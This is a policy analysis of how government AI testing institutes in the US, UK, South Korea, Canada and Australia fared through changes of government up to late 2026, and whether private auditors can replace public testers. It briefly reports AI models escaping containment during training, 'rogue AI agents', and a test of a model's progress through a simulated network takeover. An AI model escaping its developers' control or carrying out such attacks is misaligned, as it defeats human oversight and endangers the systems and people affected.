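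### Can a hired auditor replace a public tester?

For some kinds of failure, the accord adds checking that the center never provided, because it puts auditors inside the company. The OpenAI model that reached the Australian website escaped during training, before there was a finished model to hand over. A government tester who receives a model shortly before its release would learn of such an escape only if the company disclosed it. An auditor who checks a developer's containment every week might catch the weakness earlier.

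Auditors are a poor substitute for the center in most of its work. A private firm may lack the classified knowledge that some weapons tests require. Auditors for six American companies will have no reason to examine Chinese models that anyone can download. A company can also drop an auditor who reports too harshly.

The accord and the testing agreements don't cover the same companies either. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers whose testing agreements the center has announced. Microsoft has a testing agreement but didn't sign the accord. If the government treated one arrangement as a replacement for the other, at least one large company would no longer be covered.

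Financial auditing is one model for combining them. Listed companies hire and pay their own auditors, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms. The center could do part of that job within its existing mandate by writing voluntary standards for AI audits and checking a sample of the auditors' results against its own tests. The announced deadlines do not give it that role.

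Auditors could still displace the center without anyone deciding that they should. Audit firms will recruit from the same small pool of testers and can pay more. Members of Congress may also ask why taxpayers should pay for work the companies now buy themselves. But the government sometimes needs its own opinion. At the December meeting, officials repeated their assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The public can trust such a statement more if it comes from people the companies don't pay.

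### Britain under three prime ministers

The Conservatives founded the UK institute in November 2023 and lost power to Labour in July 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested frontier systems since its first month, so the election did not interrupt the work. The institute's founding director stayed for another year. The new government changed the institute's name and remit seven months after taking office.

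The second transition had more immediate effects, though it took place within one party. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer on July 20, 2026. On his first day he made Kanishka Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet and abolished the department that housed the institute. The institute went to the Cabinet Office, while most of its old department joined the business ministry. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology as scattered across government and found experts divided over the result.

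Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganize at random, and Matt Clifford, a former government adviser, called the merger "a big mistake", according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that a new department initially costs at least £15 million, with a larger loss in productivity. Downing Street replied that the merger would tie technology more closely to economic growth.

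Hogarth's fear has not clearly come true at the institute. Some of its leaders left during 2026, but it had no technical vacancies in late November. If many testers had left, it would probably have been advertising for replacements. Its position in government has improved because the AI minister works partly from the Cabinet Office and sits with the prime minister's senior colleagues.

HM Treasury added £120 million in October 2026 under a new chancellor, John Healey. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's interest in AI also grew. In July he had said little about it, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. By December, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) described him as wanting Britain "in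 the driving seat" on AI regulation.

### South Korea, Canada and Australia

South Korea had the sharpest political break of the three. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and was removed from office over it, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition succeeded him in June 2025. The Korean institute was still taking part in the network seven weeks after the election, when Yoo interviewed its head. The institute also kept its place in law. Parliament had passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in the weeks after the martial law crisis, when Lee's party already held the majority, so the new president had no reason to undo it, and it took effect on schedule. It is hard to tell from outside whether the institute has gained or lost staff under Lee.

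In Canada, Mark Carney succeeded his fellow Liberal Justin Trudeau in March 2025 and won an election the next month. Carney appointed a minister for AI, and the institute kept its name, budget and structure. This is a weak test of the institute's resilience, because the party that created it stayed in power.

Australia's Labor government endorsed the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024 and joined the international network of AI safety institutes that November, although it had no institute. It won re-election in May 2025 and announced an institute six months later. A government's priorities can therefore shift in favor of an institute without a change of party or an obvious crisis.

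| Country | Political change | What changed for the institute | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Biden to Trump, January 2025 | Name, stated priorities, directors | Testing, place in NIST, $10 million a year |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives to Labour, July 2024 | Name, work on bias, a new team on criminal misuse | Testing, director for another year, voluntary access |
| United Kingdom | Starmer to Burnham, July 2026 | Parent department, director, £120 million more | Name, testing, work with the US center |
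| South Korea | Yoon to Lee, June 2025 | A legal basis, from a law passed before the election | Parent ministry, membership of the network |
| Canada | Trudeau to Carney, March 2025 | A minister for AI above it | Name, funding, structure |
| Australia | None | An institute where there had been none | Reliance on existing laws and regulators |

### Did politics dismantle the institutes?

Governments have mostly kept their AI testing institutes, although many people expected them to be dismantled when Trump returned to office, and again when Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

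By July 20, 2026, the US center's director had resigned, and on that day the British government abolished the UK institute's parent department. The two institutes still published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on July 23. They had tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The comparison required staff, software and recent access to American models with their safeguards off.

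The network also survived, but it dropped "safety" from its name and has not published a joint test of its own since July 2025.

The pessimists have a better case about the US center's authority. The center has lost staff and two directors, and White House officials stopped its reports for several weeks. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a growing debate in Washington over who should assess advanced models. The June order gave the decision to the NSA, the accord gave part of the checking to private auditors, and the Super Intelligence Force now handles the companies. In an article about the second director's resignation, Financial Express (2026) called the center one of the government's most important bodies for evaluating frontier AI. That is true of its technical work, but officials made the year's largest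 decisions outside the center.

The American center can still run tests, but it has lost much of its influence over what happens next. A different administration could restore its standing fairly quickly because the center still has its testers. If the government had dispersed them, rebuilding would have taken years.

### Do incidents matter more than party?

The dates give some support to the idea that security scares now drive governments more than party does. Trump's government was hostile to AI rules in January 2025 and was vetting releases by June 2026, with no election in between. Mythos appeared in April, and the order followed in June. Germany endorsed the Seoul statement in 2024, and researchers gave it a detailed proposal for an institute in October 2025, but it decided to create one only in June 2026. LawAI, a legal research organization, notes that the decision came from Germany's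 National Security Council and seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. The reports of escaped models in the summer and September came shortly before the American accord, and Britain's £120 million followed in October.

Changes of party had slower and smaller effects. Labour renamed the UK institute seven months after taking office, and Trump's commerce secretary renamed the US one about five months into Trump's term. Neither change brought a large increase or cut in funding.

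On October 22, two days before the British announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. A finance ministry doesn't put together a Budget item in two days, so the decision to provide the money must have come earlier. techUK had also asked for the money in its Budget submission. The incidents probably helped, but nobody outside the Treasury can say how much.

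There are also very few cases. Three governments acted in 2026, all in response to the same few models from the same two companies, so they aren't independent tests. Australia founded its institute before Mythos existed, and Britain founded the first one without any comparable incident. South Korea and Canada have not visibly responded to the events of 2026.

Incidents create demand for action, but the politicians in office choose which body gets the work. The responses also differed between countries. In London, incidents were followed by money for the public tester. In Washington, they were followed by a larger role for the security agencies, private auditors and a new committee, while the center's appropriation did not change. Party may explain part of that difference, since a government that dislikes regulation will look for a response other than a regulator.

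### What made the institutes last

The condition of each institute in late 2026 is better evidence of which features protect an institute than survival is, because no network member has closed its institute. The comparison between Britain and the United States is the most informative.

Neither of those two is backed by a law. A statute makes abolition slow and public, and South Korea's is the clearest example of one that preserved an institute's role when the governing party changed. But laws take a long time to pass. In 2026, U.S. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which would establish AI standards and evaluation tools. They had backed a bill of the same name in 2024 that never became law. The Wilson Center also wants Congress to provide lasting authority and funding where executive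 action falls short.

The clearest difference between the UK and US cases is multi-year funding. The UK institute had a budget line running to 2030 when Burnham abolished its department, while the US center depends on a yearly vote. Canada's institute, which also has five years of funding, came through its own change of leader without visible harm.

Cross-party support has protected the US center from Congress, where the House science committee unanimously approved a bill for it. That support has done little to protect the center from the White House, because most White House interventions needed no vote. Agreement between the two main parties gives more protection in Britain, where the prime minister usually controls both the ministries and the House of Commons.

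Being useful to the security agencies helps an institute win money, and this was part of Britain's justification from the start. It can also lead an institute to lose its independence or its work. In the United States, the agencies that valued AI testing took charge of it. Germany's institute has the opposite problem because it started too narrow, though LawAI reports that a senior official, Thomas Jarzombek, has since pointed toward a broader institution.

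Britain will soon face a version of the American problem with its new National Agentic Security Unit, which was set up to deal with rogue AI agents. If the unit hires its own testers, it will compete with the institute for the same few people and eventually for the same budget. If it sends models to the institute for testing, the institute will gain a permanent client inside government with a practical use for its results.
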